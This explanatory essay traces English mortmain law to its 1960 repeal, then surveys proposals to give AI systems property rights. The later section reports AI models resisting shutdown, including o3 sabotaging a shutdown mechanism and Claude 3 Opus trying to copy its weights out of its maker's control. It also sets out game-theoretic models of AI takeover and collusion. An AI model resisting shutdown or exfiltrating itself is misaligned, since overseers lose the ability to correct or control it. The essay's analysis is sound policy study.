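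Few donors did. Mary herself re-established a handful of religious houses, including Westminster Abbey, largely with property the Crown still held. She died in November 1558, less than four years into the suspension, and Elizabeth I's first Parliament closed the houses again. Westminster's monks, who had lost their estates in 1540, lost them a second time. Donors in the 1550s who wanted perpetual prayers had good reason to doubt that any monastery would last.

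## From the Mortmain Act of 1736 to repeal in 1960

Elizabeth I's Parliaments relaxed the mortmain rules to encourage charitable giving. Almshouses, hospitals and schools now received the kind of gifts that had once gone to monasteries. According to a speaker in a later parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, an Act of 1597 let anyone found a hospital or house of correction that held land worth up to £200 a year in mortmain.

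Since 1540, landowners had also been able to leave land by will without the nominees previously needed. An MP argued in Parliament on 16 March 1854, according to Hansard, that once this freedom extended to charitable purposes, it and the Statute of Uses together let donors evade the medieval statutes completely.

By then lords had little reason to object. Parliament had abolished knight's service in 1660, along with wardship and marriage, so a lord who lost a tenant to a corporation lost hardly any income.

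The Crown's power to license exceptions became uncertain after the Revolution of 1688, because Parliament had just condemned James II for setting statutes aside and a mortmain licence seemed to do much the same. According to the 1860 *Britannica*, these doubts led to the *Mortmain Act 1695*, which became law in 1696. It confirmed that the king could license anyone to give or hold land in mortmain, whoever the land was held from. In 1279 the lords had the first claim to forfeited land, but now the king could permit a transfer without their consent. Parliament explained that without such licences people could not endow colleges, schools and other "good and publick Uses".

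### The fear of Queen Anne's Bounty

Forty years later Parliament changed direction. In 1704 Queen Anne had given up the clerical taxes that Henry VIII took over from the pope and used them to set up Queen Anne's Bounty, a fund for poor clergy. Under its constitution, the fund could receive any amount of property despite the mortmain statutes.

*The Mortmain Act, 1736* (Gareth Jones, 2011) describes how much this alarmed people at a time when the clergy were unusually unpopular. (This Jones is a historian of charity law, not the Jones who studied the fenland abbeys.) Laymen feared that the Bounty would eventually own all the land in the kingdom. They also believed that medieval priests had terrified dying people into leaving land to the Church, and expected the Georgian clergy to try the same.

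Sir Joseph Jekyll, a senior Chancery judge who also sat in the Commons, introduced a bill in March 1736 (1735 in the calendar then in use). In the Lords, Lord Hervey gave a famous speech on the Bounty, and Hansard reports that its supporters tried and failed to have it exempted.

The fear turned out to be groundless, as Lord Herschell, a former Lord Chancellor, told the Lords on 18 June 1891 (Hansard). Another peer pointed out in the same debate that the Bounty held much of its land on behalf of individual rectors and vicars. In 1844, a Commons committee could not establish what circumstances had led to the Act.

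In the Act's preamble, Parliament complained of "large and improvident" gifts by "languishing or dying persons" at the expense of their lawful heirs. It also invoked Magna Carta and the later mortmain bans, although their feudal purpose had gone. The preamble is printed in *The Mortmain Act, 1736* (1969), an appendix to Gareth Jones's book.

### What a donor had to do

The Act of 1736 applied to gifts of land for any charitable purpose, and to gifts of money to be spent on land for such a purpose. The donor had to make the gift by deed before two witnesses, at least twelve months before dying. The deed had to be enrolled in the Court of Chancery within six months of signing. The gift had to take effect immediately, be irrevocable, and reserve no benefit for the donor.

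Suppose an unmarried landowner signs a deed on 1 March 1740 giving a farm to five neighbours for the support of a village school. They must enrol the deed by 1 September and start spending the rents on the school immediately. She cannot keep the rents for the rest of her life or reserve a right to revoke the gift. If she dies in February 1741, the gift is void and the farm passes to her heir. If she instead leaves the farm to the school in her will, the gift fails, however long before her death she signed the will.

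The nephew now had the role that Edward I had given to feudal lords. He stood to gain the whole farm and, as family, was likely to hear about the gift, so the Crown did not have to do anything.

Lord Cranworth, who proposed changes to the Act in 1861, said that people called it the Mortmain Act "not very accurately" (Hansard, 15 March 1861). The Act applied to gifts for charitable purposes, even if the new owners were individuals rather than a corporation. The older requirement of a Crown licence applied to corporations whatever their purpose, so some gifts had to satisfy both rules.

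| Transaction in 1740 | Crown licence | Rules of 1736 |
|---|---|---|
| A trading company buys a warehouse | Needed, unless its charter already allowed it | Did not apply |
| A landowner gives a farm to neighbours for a school | Not needed | Applied |
| A landowner gives a farm to an incorporated hospital | Needed, unless its charter already allowed it | Applied |
| A landowner leaves a farm to an Oxford college | Needed, unless its charter already allowed it | Did not apply |

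The college escaped the rules of 1736 because Oxford, Cambridge, Eton and Winchester had protested against the bill. Parliament exempted the two universities and their colleges, and the scholars of Eton, Winchester and Westminster. It later passed special Acts for other favoured institutions. By 1891, Herschell said, some London hospitals could accept land by will while the same gift to another hospital was void.

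Herschell thought that the Act had two aims, to stop corporations accumulating land and, probably, to protect heirs. Its terms suit the protection of heirs much better. A charity could still buy as much land as it could afford, subject to any licence it needed, and a healthy donor could give it any amount. Only gifts made near death or by will were at risk. The emphasis on land also fits this reading, since in English law the "heir" was the person who inherited land, usually the eldest son, and Parliament was full of landowners with heirs of their own.

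### The argument over repeal in 1846

The fullest defence of the Act came in 1846, when Lord John Manners, who had chaired the 1844 committee, proposed to repeal it and Sir James Graham, the Home Secretary, opposed him. Hansard reports the debate at length.

Graham argued that a man who gave away land he could still enjoy made a real sacrifice, while a dying man gave up nothing himself and might hope to atone for a misspent life with land his heirs would otherwise inherit. Herschell later made the obvious reply that English law did not generally protect heirs from being disinherited. A landowner could leave everything to a stranger, so it was odd to stop him from leaving a field to a hospital.

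Manners had a good way to test whether clergymen would press the dying for gifts. The Act restricted gifts of money only if the money was for land, so clergymen could have been pressing the dying for cash throughout the previous century. Manners said he had heard many strange charges against clergymen, including one of hunting on a Sunday, but had never heard of one improperly obtaining a bequest. Such pressure would have been hard to prove, since the main witness was dead, but disappointed relatives had every reason to complain about it.

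Graham answered by pointing to Manners's own bill. If a donor gave more than half his property to charity, the bill required three witnesses, one of them his doctor, to certify that he was of sound mind. Manners evidently thought there was some danger, but he applied the safeguard to money as well as land, which was more consistent than the existing law.

The two men also disagreed about the land market. Graham said that the British Isles were small, that increasingly wealthy buyers wanted land, and that the law should not take more of it out of commerce. Manners had anticipated this objection, saying that a clergyman's tenant farmed as well as a squire's and citing the Bishop of London's opinion that Church land changed hands as often as most other land. The bishop was hardly neutral, and how well land is farmed has no bearing on whether it comes up for sale. Graham's argument also had a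 problem, because the Act let charities buy land and so did little to keep it on the market.

Graham also argued that donors had plenty of other property to give. Legacy duty returns showed that £45.6 million of personal property had passed by will in 1845, and over £1,339 million since 1797. Personal property meant everything except freehold land, and he said that the Act restricted none of it. He was wrong because money lent on mortgage was personal property, but the courts treated it as an interest in land and held charitable bequests of it void. Manners quoted a lawyer named Grove, who had told the Manchester Law Association that the largest charitable bequests he had known failed completely for this reason. The donor's wealth was all in mortgages, and his solicitor had not warned him.

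Graham moved to put off the bill for six months, Parliament's usual way of killing one, and it never became law.

### A gift to the Catholic minister at Kendal

*Thornber v Wilson*, a case from the 1850s, shows how fine the distinctions could be. A donor left the surplus income from some land to "the then minister of the Roman Catholic chapel at Kendal". vLex's report of *Corcoran v O'Kane*, a later case that followed *Thornber*, explains the reasoning.

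The Act did not prevent anyone from leaving land, or the income from it, to a priest as a friend, because a gift to the man himself was private and therefore valid. But a gift to him as minister was charitable, because it supported a religious office, and it was void if made by will.

The judge, Vice-Chancellor Kindersley, held the gift void because of how the donor had described the recipient. The will did not name anyone, and "then" referred to whoever held the post when the gift took effect, so Kindersley concluded that the donor had not acted from any "personal regard". If the will had named the minister and left him the money outright, he could have kept it, and could have spent it on the chapel if he wished.

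Medieval judges had faced a similar question when deciding whether an abbey's goods belonged to the abbot or to his office. Donors also returned to a medieval solution. Herschell described people who left property to an individual and relied on his honour to use it for a charity. The charity could not force him to do so, just as a priory in the 1380s probably could not rely on Chancery to control its nominees.

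The 1736 Act also applied to gifts of money to be spent on land. A Dean of Westminster left £5,000 to build a church in a neglected part of London, and the courts held all but £500 of it void because the church would need a site. The £500 probably survived because an Act of 1803 allowed gifts of up to that amount for church building. Manners told this story to show that the 1736 Act was obstructing the private charity on which the state claimed to rely.

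### Companies that could hold land

While Parliament was refusing to let charities inherit land, it let a new kind of perpetual owner, the for-profit registered company, hold as much as it liked. The *Joint Stock Companies Act 1856* allowed people to form a company by registration and limited landholding only for companies that did not trade for profit. These could hold two acres unless the Board of Trade, a government department, allowed them more. The *Companies Act, 1862*, applied the limit to companies formed for art, science, religion, charity or similar purposes. Later Acts stated explicitly that registered companies did not need a mortmain licence.

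A mining company could therefore own half a county indefinitely, while a scientific society needed permission to hold more than two acres. This distinction would have made little sense in Edward I's time, but the feudal payments had since gone, and a trading company had reasons to sell land that an abbey did not. Its directors could find better uses for the money, canon law did not restrict them, and creditors could force a sale if the business failed. Even if the company kept its land, its shares passed from one mortal owner to another.

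### The duty of 1885

The last of these points mattered to the Treasury because the state now taxed property when its owner died. Legacy duty applied mainly to money and goods, and succession duty, introduced in 1853, applied mainly to land. An old guild or a club with no shareholders never paid either. Feudal lords had complained of much the same loss six centuries earlier. In 1885 Parliament introduced a yearly tax to make up for the missing duties.

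Under the *Customs and Inland Revenue Act, 1885*, the tax applied to corporations and to property held on permanent trusts that escaped the existing duties. The rate was 5 per cent of yearly income after management costs and other necessary expenses. An estate producing £20 a year after costs would owe £1 a year. If the land was worth twenty years' income, or £400, thirty years of payments would total £30, or 7.5 per cent of its value, ignoring interest. For owners that did not die, the tax thus resembled a moderate death duty paid in instalments.

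The exemptions, which the Irish Statute Book sets out in full, covered most of the property that had traditionally caused concern. They applied to property devoted to religion, charity, education, literature, science or the fine arts, as well as government property, property used for the benefit of the public or a locality, and the property of friendly societies and savings banks.

Trading companies were exempt because duty was already charged on their shares when a shareholder died, as John Hibbert explained for the government (Hansard, 21 May 1885). Other bodies paid nothing on property acquired in the past thirty years if they had bought it with voluntary contributions, or if legacy or succession duty had been paid when they acquired it. Thirty years is about a generation, so the second exemption ended at roughly the time when a human owner might have died and duty fallen due again.

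One critic, in Hansard for 23 July 1885, said that the tax was not worth having given its exemptions. The yields for three years in the 1950s, reported in Hansard for 7 March 1957, support his view.

| Financial year | Yield | Cost of collection | Cost as share of yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | £108,000 | £4,700 | 4.4 per cent |
| 1954–55 | £126,000 | £5,300 | 4.2 per cent |
| 1955–56 | £121,000 | £5,600 | 4.6 per cent |

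A yield of £121,000 at 5 per cent implies taxable income of only about £2.4 million a year nationally. Most of it belonged to the City of London's livery companies (the successors of its medieval trade guilds), professional bodies and clubs. A tax office at Worthing collected the duty, and the minister could not tell a peer who asked whether that office had any other work.

The duty was sound in principle because it let Parliament recover revenue lost through perpetual ownership without forbidding anyone to hold land. But Parliament chose to charge very few perpetual owners, so the duty was never a test of how far a tax could replace a ban.

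### The Acts of 1888 and 1891

In 1888 Parliament gathered the main mortmain statutes into one Act. The new Act restated their rules and repealed the originals, including those of 1279, 1391 and 1531–32 and almost all of the Act of 1736. A corporation still needed a licence or some other statutory authority to hold land, and a charitable gift of land still had to meet the conditions set in 1736.

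Parliament had relaxed the law in minor ways. *Of An Estate In Fee Simple Part 4*, a chapter from a Victorian textbook, notes that from 1861 a donor could reserve a nominal rent, although reserving a real rent still made the gift void. An Act of 1870, also in the Irish Statute Book, let charities lend their own money on mortgage without breaking mortmain law, but it did not help a donor who wanted to leave them a mortgage.

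By 1891, the courts' rulings on what counted as an interest in land had produced absurd results. Herschell told the Lords that a donor could leave a charity bonds issued by Dewsbury or Wakefield but not by Salford or Oldham, and could leave Leicester's bonds but not its 3½ per cent stock. A man who had left a charity his East India Stock would invalidate the gift if he moved the money into stock of the Metropolitan Board of Works, which ran London's sewers. Herschell could see no benefit in these distinctions except to lawyers, since all these people were just investing their savings.

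His bill removed investments of this kind from the law. It also allowed anyone to leave land itself to charity by will, but required the charity to sell it within a year. If the charity did not, an official trustee would sell the land and give the charity the proceeds. The charity got the value of the gift, and the land went back on the market. The Act as passed counted the year from the donor's death and allowed extensions.

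This separated two questions that the Act of 1736 had treated as one. Herschell saw no reason to limit what a donor could leave to charity, but many people still disliked charities becoming large landowners. He kept the compulsory sale partly because he expected great opposition without it. He also said that Scotland had never had such a law and that he had heard of no abuse there. This supported the bill, but it also made the compulsory sale look less necessary.

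Lord Colchester objected that charities that sold their land would lose the growth in its value. Land that some had received centuries earlier had risen in value from a few pounds to thousands. But a fair price already includes the growth that people expect, so a charity that sold would miss only unexpected gains, and it would also avoid unexpected losses. Colchester admitted that farmland was not very profitable at the time.

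Lord Cranbrook had a better objection, which was that if someone left a plot as the site for a building, a forced sale would defeat the purpose of the gift. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, sensibly distinguished land that a charity occupied from land that it held as an investment. The final Act followed him by allowing a charity, with official approval, to keep land that it needed to occupy.

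A gift made by deed less than a year before death remained void. A dying landowner could now give a field to a hospital by will but not by deed, whereas under the 1736 Act land could be given to charity only by deed.

### A lease that nobody wanted

The ban on unlicensed corporations holding land had one last revival in the 1950s. In 1953 Arffe Limited, a company registered in the Republic of Ireland, acquired a lease of some houses in Hammersmith, west London. The lease ran for 99 years from September 1858 and had less than five years left. Because Arffe was an Irish company without a mortmain licence, the transfer broke the Act of 1888, under which such land "shall be forfeited to Her Majesty".

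Although medieval kings had wanted forfeited land, the Crown did not want this lease, because old leases usually obliged the tenant to carry out expensive repairs. The Court of Appeal had recently decided in another case that forfeiture was automatic. If that was right, any tenant with a house in disrepair could pass the repair bill to the Crown by transferring the lease to an unlicensed company.

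The freeholders argued that this had happened at Hammersmith, and the Attorney General denied it. In *Attorney General v Parsons* (1955), Earl Jowitt noted in the House of Lords that forfeiture had never been automatic under the statute of 1279. A lord had to enter the land, and the king had to begin an inquiry. The Lords decided that the same was true under the Act of 1888, so the lease belonged to Arffe until the Crown chose to take it.

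### Why Parliament repealed the law in 1960

Lord Kilmuir, the Lord Chancellor, gave the government's reasons for repeal in Hansard for 1 March 1960. He said that mortmain law was a feudal anachronism that had lost its purpose, that it applied only to a "capricious selection of corporations", and that it had often proved a trap for property lawyers, as the Hammersmith case had just shown. A committee under Lord Nathan had advised Parliament in 1952 to end the restrictions on leaving land to charity.

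The law lasted so long partly because it was hard to repeal without also revising charity law, as R. A. Butler, the Home Secretary, explained in Hansard for 28 April 1960. The government included the repeal in a much larger bill on charities.

Section 38 of the *Charities Act 1960* repealed the mortmain Acts and the two-acre limit on charitable companies. It also protected corporations that were holding land without a licence, unless someone had already begun to claim the land. Charities that had inherited land under the Act of 1891 and not yet sold it could keep it. The mortmain laws of Northern Ireland stayed in force until its own parliament decided otherwise.

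Some of the old dangers had passed. Lords no longer depended on wardships, and trading companies had held land freely for about a century without halting the land market. Disinherited families now had other protection, because since 1938 courts had been able to order maintenance for a spouse and some children from a dead person's estate, regardless of the will. Manners had proposed something similar in 1846.

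The Act of 1960 did more to address the other sense of the dead hand, the outdated instructions of a dead donor. Courts already had a power called *cy-près*, from the law French for "as near as possible", to give a charity a new purpose when the old one failed. They had sometimes used it strangely, and in 1891 Lord Selborne complained that a court had redirected a gift from Jewish purposes, which the law did not allow, to Christian education. Before 1960, a court usually had to find that the donor's purpose had become impossible. Under the Act it could use the power in more cases, such as when two charities would work better with their funds combined. The Act also created a public register of charities and gave the Charity Commissioners, who supervised them, stronger powers against abuse.

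None of this limited how much land a charity could own or how long it could keep it. Estates Gazette explains that charities were exempt from the rule against perpetuities, which at that time stopped private trusts from tying up property for longer than the life of someone already living plus twenty-one years. A charity could buy land and keep it, as it always could with the right permission, and it no longer had to sell land it inherited.

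Parliament therefore repealed the limit on perpetual landholding without replacing it. Kilmuir and Butler offered no estimate of how much land charities held or how fast their holdings were growing, and would have struggled to produce one. Kilmuir thought there might be 150,000 charities to register, but no complete list had ever existed, and the new register was expected to take five years or more to fill.

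## Proposals to let AI systems own property

After Parliament repealed the mortmain laws in 1960, corporations of every kind could hold land for as long as they existed. An AI system cannot own land or anything else, because in law it is somebody's property. Several writers now want to change this, mostly for human safety. They think an AI system with something to lose would have less reason to turn against people.

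### Present law and the states that ban AI personhood

Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an AI system in the United States has no legal rights or duties, however capable it is. The company that owns it may copy, restrict, alter or delete it. No court will enforce a bargain the system makes, and the owner can take whatever it earns.

Some states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties, including companies. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The same article, published in June 2026, lists a Tennessee bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had signed it two months earlier. AI Frontiers'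 *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* also lists Tennessee among the states with such a law, which brings the total to four.

The total may have been higher than four by late 2026, because other legislatures were considering bills during the year. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these bills, counts eight states that had considered one without passing it. Some of the newer bills mention property. AI Frontiers describes bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would bar AI systems from owning property, marrying, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for a harm. Missouri's House bill, *HB 1769*, would rule out "any form of legal personhood" for AI systems, according to its official summary.

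These laws change little for now, since AI systems owned nothing before legislators passed them. They mainly stop courts from recognising an AI owner before the legislature has decided to allow it. A legislature can repeal them like any ordinary statute, though repeal may be slow, so The Regulatory Review overstates its objection that each law closes the question permanently.

### Three ways an AI system could have assets

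Writers on AI property have different arrangements in mind. Suppose an AI system designs a vaccine and a drug company pays $1 million for the design. The system might keep the money as property it had earned. Its makers might instead put the money into a company or a trust and let the system decide how to spend it. Or a legislature might grant every qualifying system a fixed amount of compute (the chips, electricity and data-centre capacity on which AI systems run), whether or not the system had done any work.

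| Arrangement | Legal owner | What limits the amount | Position under present law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property the AI system earns | The AI system | What other people will pay for its work | Its owner can take the proceeds |
| A legal entitlement to compute | The AI system | The grant to each system, times the number of systems | No such right exists |
| Assets people hold for it | People, or a company they own | What they choose to set aside | Possible, but the AI system cannot enforce the arrangement |

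A ban on AI personhood rules out the first two arrangements but not necessarily the third, in which the owner is a person or company the law already recognises.

### Trade as an alternative to conflict

Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed case for earned property. They want AI systems to have private law rights, as companies already do. These are the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injury.

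Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns future AI systems that can do most kinds of valuable work, carry out long plans and pursue goals that differ somewhat from those of their makers. A company would have good reason to replace such a system, because one whose goals overlap with the company's by 80 per cent is worth much more to it than one with an overlap of 40 per cent. The system would foresee this and have reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model the problem as a two-player game with invented payoffs.

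| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI system down or retraining it to have different goals. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking earns a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an aggressive one. So both attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

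Salib and Goldstein think that protecting AI systems from deletion would be too fragile a remedy. A company would still make the system work for its benefit but would have to treat it better, in effect giving the system part of the company's 5,000. The system will obey only if it receives more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A transfer of 1,500 satisfies both conditions. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would satisfy both, because giving up even 1,000 would leave humans with 2,999. The protection also costs humans money, so AI systems would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

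Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might supply a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked. Ordinary courts could enforce many small contracts of this kind, but not a contract never to attack each other, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack, and it can go on trading.

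This calculation counts a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just require more trades, but this is not always true, because gains discounted at a steady rate add up to a finite total. At 5 per cent a year, one trade a year for ever is worth only 63, far short of 5,000, while one trade a day is worth about 22,000. Peace is therefore the better choice only if trade is frequent, or large compared with what an attacker could seize. This is an assumption of the model, though it may well be true of an economy in which AI systems make billions of contracts.

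Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, peace depends on trust, because a side that expects to be attacked still does better to attack than to trade. On the model's figures, if a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, each side must be about 99.9 per cent sure of the other's good intentions before trading makes sense. If it is worth 10,000, a slightly more than one in six chance that the other side means well is enough. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. Humans would be giving up free labour, which should help to convince later systems that humans mean to trade.

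Another of their examples does not depend on future trade. Suppose humans and AI systems are competing for a fixed stock of resources. A war would destroy 20 per cent of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. By fighting, each side would get on average half of the remaining 80 per cent, or 40 per cent of the original stock. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40 per cent.

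The example shows that a peaceful bargain is possible, but not that it would be good for humans. If the AI systems had a 90 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth 72 per cent to them and 8 per cent to humans. The AI systems could then demand a settlement that left humans with little more than 8 per cent.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. In one randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence reasonably supports the general idea that trade encourages peace, but it comes from humans, who, unlike AI systems, can't copy themselves or work without sleep.

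### Whether AI systems would still need people

The trade argument works in the long run only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to become better than people at every task they value, but think trade could continue even then.

These proposals rely on comparative advantage, the standard economic explanation of why a skilled producer still buys from a less skilled one. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant.

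An AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain the servers in a data centre. If using robots for this work required chips to steer them, hiring people would free those chips for more valuable work. People do not need advanced chips to live, so employing them would not use up the system's supply.

AI systems need energy. A system short of energy would have to share it with its human workers, and if it could do their work using less energy than they do, it would be better off keeping all of it. Salib and Goldstein accept that their case for AI rights fails here, since the system would have reason to "let humans starve in the dark". Whether trade protects people therefore depends partly on which resource runs short first, and nobody can be confident about that. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful system might solve an energy shortage by developing nuclear fusion, which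 is possible but a weak safeguard.

### Rights, duties and the way back

Salib and Goldstein admit that private law rights would let AI systems build up wealth, and that a system might use its wealth to overpower humanity. They argue that the danger arises only if the system starts out strong enough to threaten people but still has something to fear from a fight. It must then use its rights to become so powerful that it no longer gains from trade or fears a fight. In that case, granting the rights would have delayed the conflict and made it much worse.

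To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI system could not spend money on weapons or political influence, or improve its own capabilities without human oversight. It might have to record what it used its compute for, disclose information to regulators and hand over copies of its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Penalties would depend on how far a breach had moved the system towards ungovernable power, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone.

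They argue that such duties would be useless without the rights, because a system that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose, whereas one with property can pay a fine. They would also deny AI systems some rights that people have, including the right to reproduce. AI systems are so easy to copy that an unlimited right to reproduce could soon result in far more AI systems than people.

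These duties limit what an AI system may do with its wealth but not how much it may have. They also depend on regulators being able to tell an investment from an attempt to gain power, and buying a chip factory might be both. In case regulation fails, Salib and Goldstein suggest a further deterrent, a mechanism that could cripple the world's production of advanced chips in an emergency. They call this a "dead-hand system" after a Russian arrangement for launching nuclear weapons if the country's leaders were dead, not after mortmain.

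Salib and Goldstein also consider whether granting AI systems rights might be irreversible. Once the systems had contracts and property and were part of everyday business, people might find it hard to agree to take their rights away. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would want to do so only after AI systems had done something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power. They argue that the public would then unite against the systems, and that legal rights would do little to prevent a response.

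This answer addresses a violent takeover attempt but not the peaceful accumulation of property. If AI systems came to own most of the economy without breaking any law, there might never be a single event that united people against them. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, which depends on AI systems trusting humans to respect their rights. Salib and Goldstein could say that only systems that attacked people would lose their rights. But a frightened public might not distinguish the system that attacked from the others, and peaceful systems would have reason to worry about that in advance.

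### Property as a rule that protects everyone

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes a similar proposal without assuming that AI systems will need human workers. He thinks AI systems that own property would respect human property to protect their own.

Assadi's example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and Alaska could not resist them by force. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder whose property was next, and people who fear confiscation stop working and investing. Similarly, if a group of AI systems seized all human property, each member would have to consider whether the others might later turn on it. On this view, people could keep their property even if their labour were worthless and they lived entirely on rents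 and dividends.

Assadi also sees a commercial benefit in letting AI systems keep their wages. A company would recover the cost of training a system only if the system chose to repay it. Companies would have a strong reason to make systems that wanted to repay them, and so to solve the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take those goals as given.

The argument holds only if no other rule about property would suit AI systems better. Assadi considers three alternatives. A single AI might become powerful enough to own everything. A group of systems might cooperate so well that they no longer needed property rules among themselves. Or AI systems might agree to respect one another's property but not humans' property.

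Assadi thinks the first possibility would require a very rapid increase in AI capability, driven by AI systems improving their own software. Improvement can speed up without limit if software efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of total research effort. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that this has been true in recent years. But he gives runaway improvement only a 5 to 10 per cent chance, because the supply of chips would be fixed while it happened and the systems would have to generate all their own data. He was writing when the best models still struggled to book a flight, so readers may want a more recent estimate.

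He argues against the second possibility on the grounds that intelligence does not remove the ordinary obstacles to agreement. Two parties may still be unable to reveal their strength without giving away an advantage, or to guarantee that they will keep a promise. AI systems might jointly design another AI to enforce their agreements, but one party could hide a flaw in it. He also points out that Amazon does not confiscate the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though the company is far better organised.

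The third possibility is the most serious, because "AI systems only" is a simple rule that every AI system could understand. Assadi answers that giving AI systems property would make the line between them and humans less important, because the two would work in the same firms and under the same law, and an AI might have more in common with its human partners than with a rival AI. He adds that slave revolts have sometimes led to indiscriminate massacres, and that AI systems without rights would have an obvious reason to join forces.

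The historical evidence for Assadi's argument is mixed. He notes that British rulers did not confiscate all property in India and that even the Mongols left conquered peoples with some of theirs. But he accepts that European settlers destroyed native society in Tasmania in the nineteenth century, and concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful and separate society of AI systems appeared suddenly. Rulers have also taken everything from one clearly defined group without alarming other owners much. Henry VIII did this when he closed the monasteries, and he still sold their land at nearly the usual price. Humans would also be a clearly defined group, so Assadi's argument is strongest while ownership is thoroughly mixed and weakens if humans become a small and easily separated class of owners.

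### Companies that AI systems would run

A more cautious proposal leaves ownership with humans. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) begin *How to Count AIs* with the practical problem that nobody can punish or reward an AI system without knowing which system it is. They imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can say which one decided to use the network.

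Copying also complicates property rights. If an AI system owns $1 million and someone copies it, the law needs to settle whether the copy owns half of the money, all of it jointly with the original, or nothing. Experiments offer limited evidence of how AI systems themselves would treat a copy. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When researchers added to the prompt that the machine held the only copy of the model, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This suggests that some models treat a copy's survival as partly their own, but a response to a change in a prompt's wording is weak evidence about ownership.

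The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold money and compute, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. The human owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers to other systems. One system might be allowed to read emails but not spend money, and another to make purchases of up to $100. No action would count as the company's without the certificate. A public register would show who owned each company and let a seller check within a fraction of a second whether an AI system had authority to buy.

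The company would own the assets however many AI systems worked for it, so copying a system would not create a new owner. The managers would also have a reason to copy carefully, because every copy would use the company's compute, and a copy with different goals might misuse the company's money. Companies that chose their AI managers badly would run out of resources and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave as though they had consistent goals, which would make fines and damages effective.

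Companies might not adopt the scheme voluntarily, since some sellers would rather not know whom they are dealing with, and road accident victims do not choose who hits them. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require every AI system that acts independently in public to work through an A-corp. Businesses would have to check its credentials, much as banks check their customers' identities.

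Parts of the scheme already have legal models. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that software can govern through a "consensus algorithm", although Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. Tennessee can recognise these organisations and still deny personhood to AI, because the legal person is the organisation, not the software. The bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin might be a greater obstacle to the scheme, because an AI manager could count as holding corporate office.

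An A-corp lets AI systems control property without owning it. This should reassure people who worry mainly about who receives the profits, but it does less for those who worry about who makes the decisions, because owners may be unable to supervise managers whose actions they cannot follow.

### An inalienable right to compute

Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (November 2026) goes furthest. She argues that attempts to control advanced AI systems by threatening to change or delete them teach the systems to hide their real goals. She cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, when given an opportunity, tried to copy its weights out of the company's control in 35 to 80 per cent of runs in one setting, but in only 0.5 per cent when it had no information about plans to retrain it. The experimenters constructed the situation, so these figures do not measure how often a model would try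 this in ordinary use.

Sekatskaya proposes a social contract between humans and sufficiently advanced AI systems that would give the systems two basic rights. Deleting a system would be a crime, and each system would own its weights and the compute it needed to exist. This ownership would be inalienable in the same sense as a person's right to bodily integrity. In return, the systems would pay taxes and bear legal liability. She argues that AI systems' main reason to seize control is that humans can switch them off, so a takeover would be an unnecessary risk if their existence were secure. She also expects rival systems to help suppress any system that attempted a takeover.

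The proposal addresses the fear of shutdown more directly than a right to earn money does, because a system without customers would still have compute to run on. But it would weaken the penalties Salib and Goldstein rely on. Courts could collect fines only from an AI system's other property, and creditors could not take its compute however much it owed them. If the system stopped doing anything useful, nobody could move its chips to better work without its consent, and perhaps even its consent would not be enough if the right is truly inalienable.

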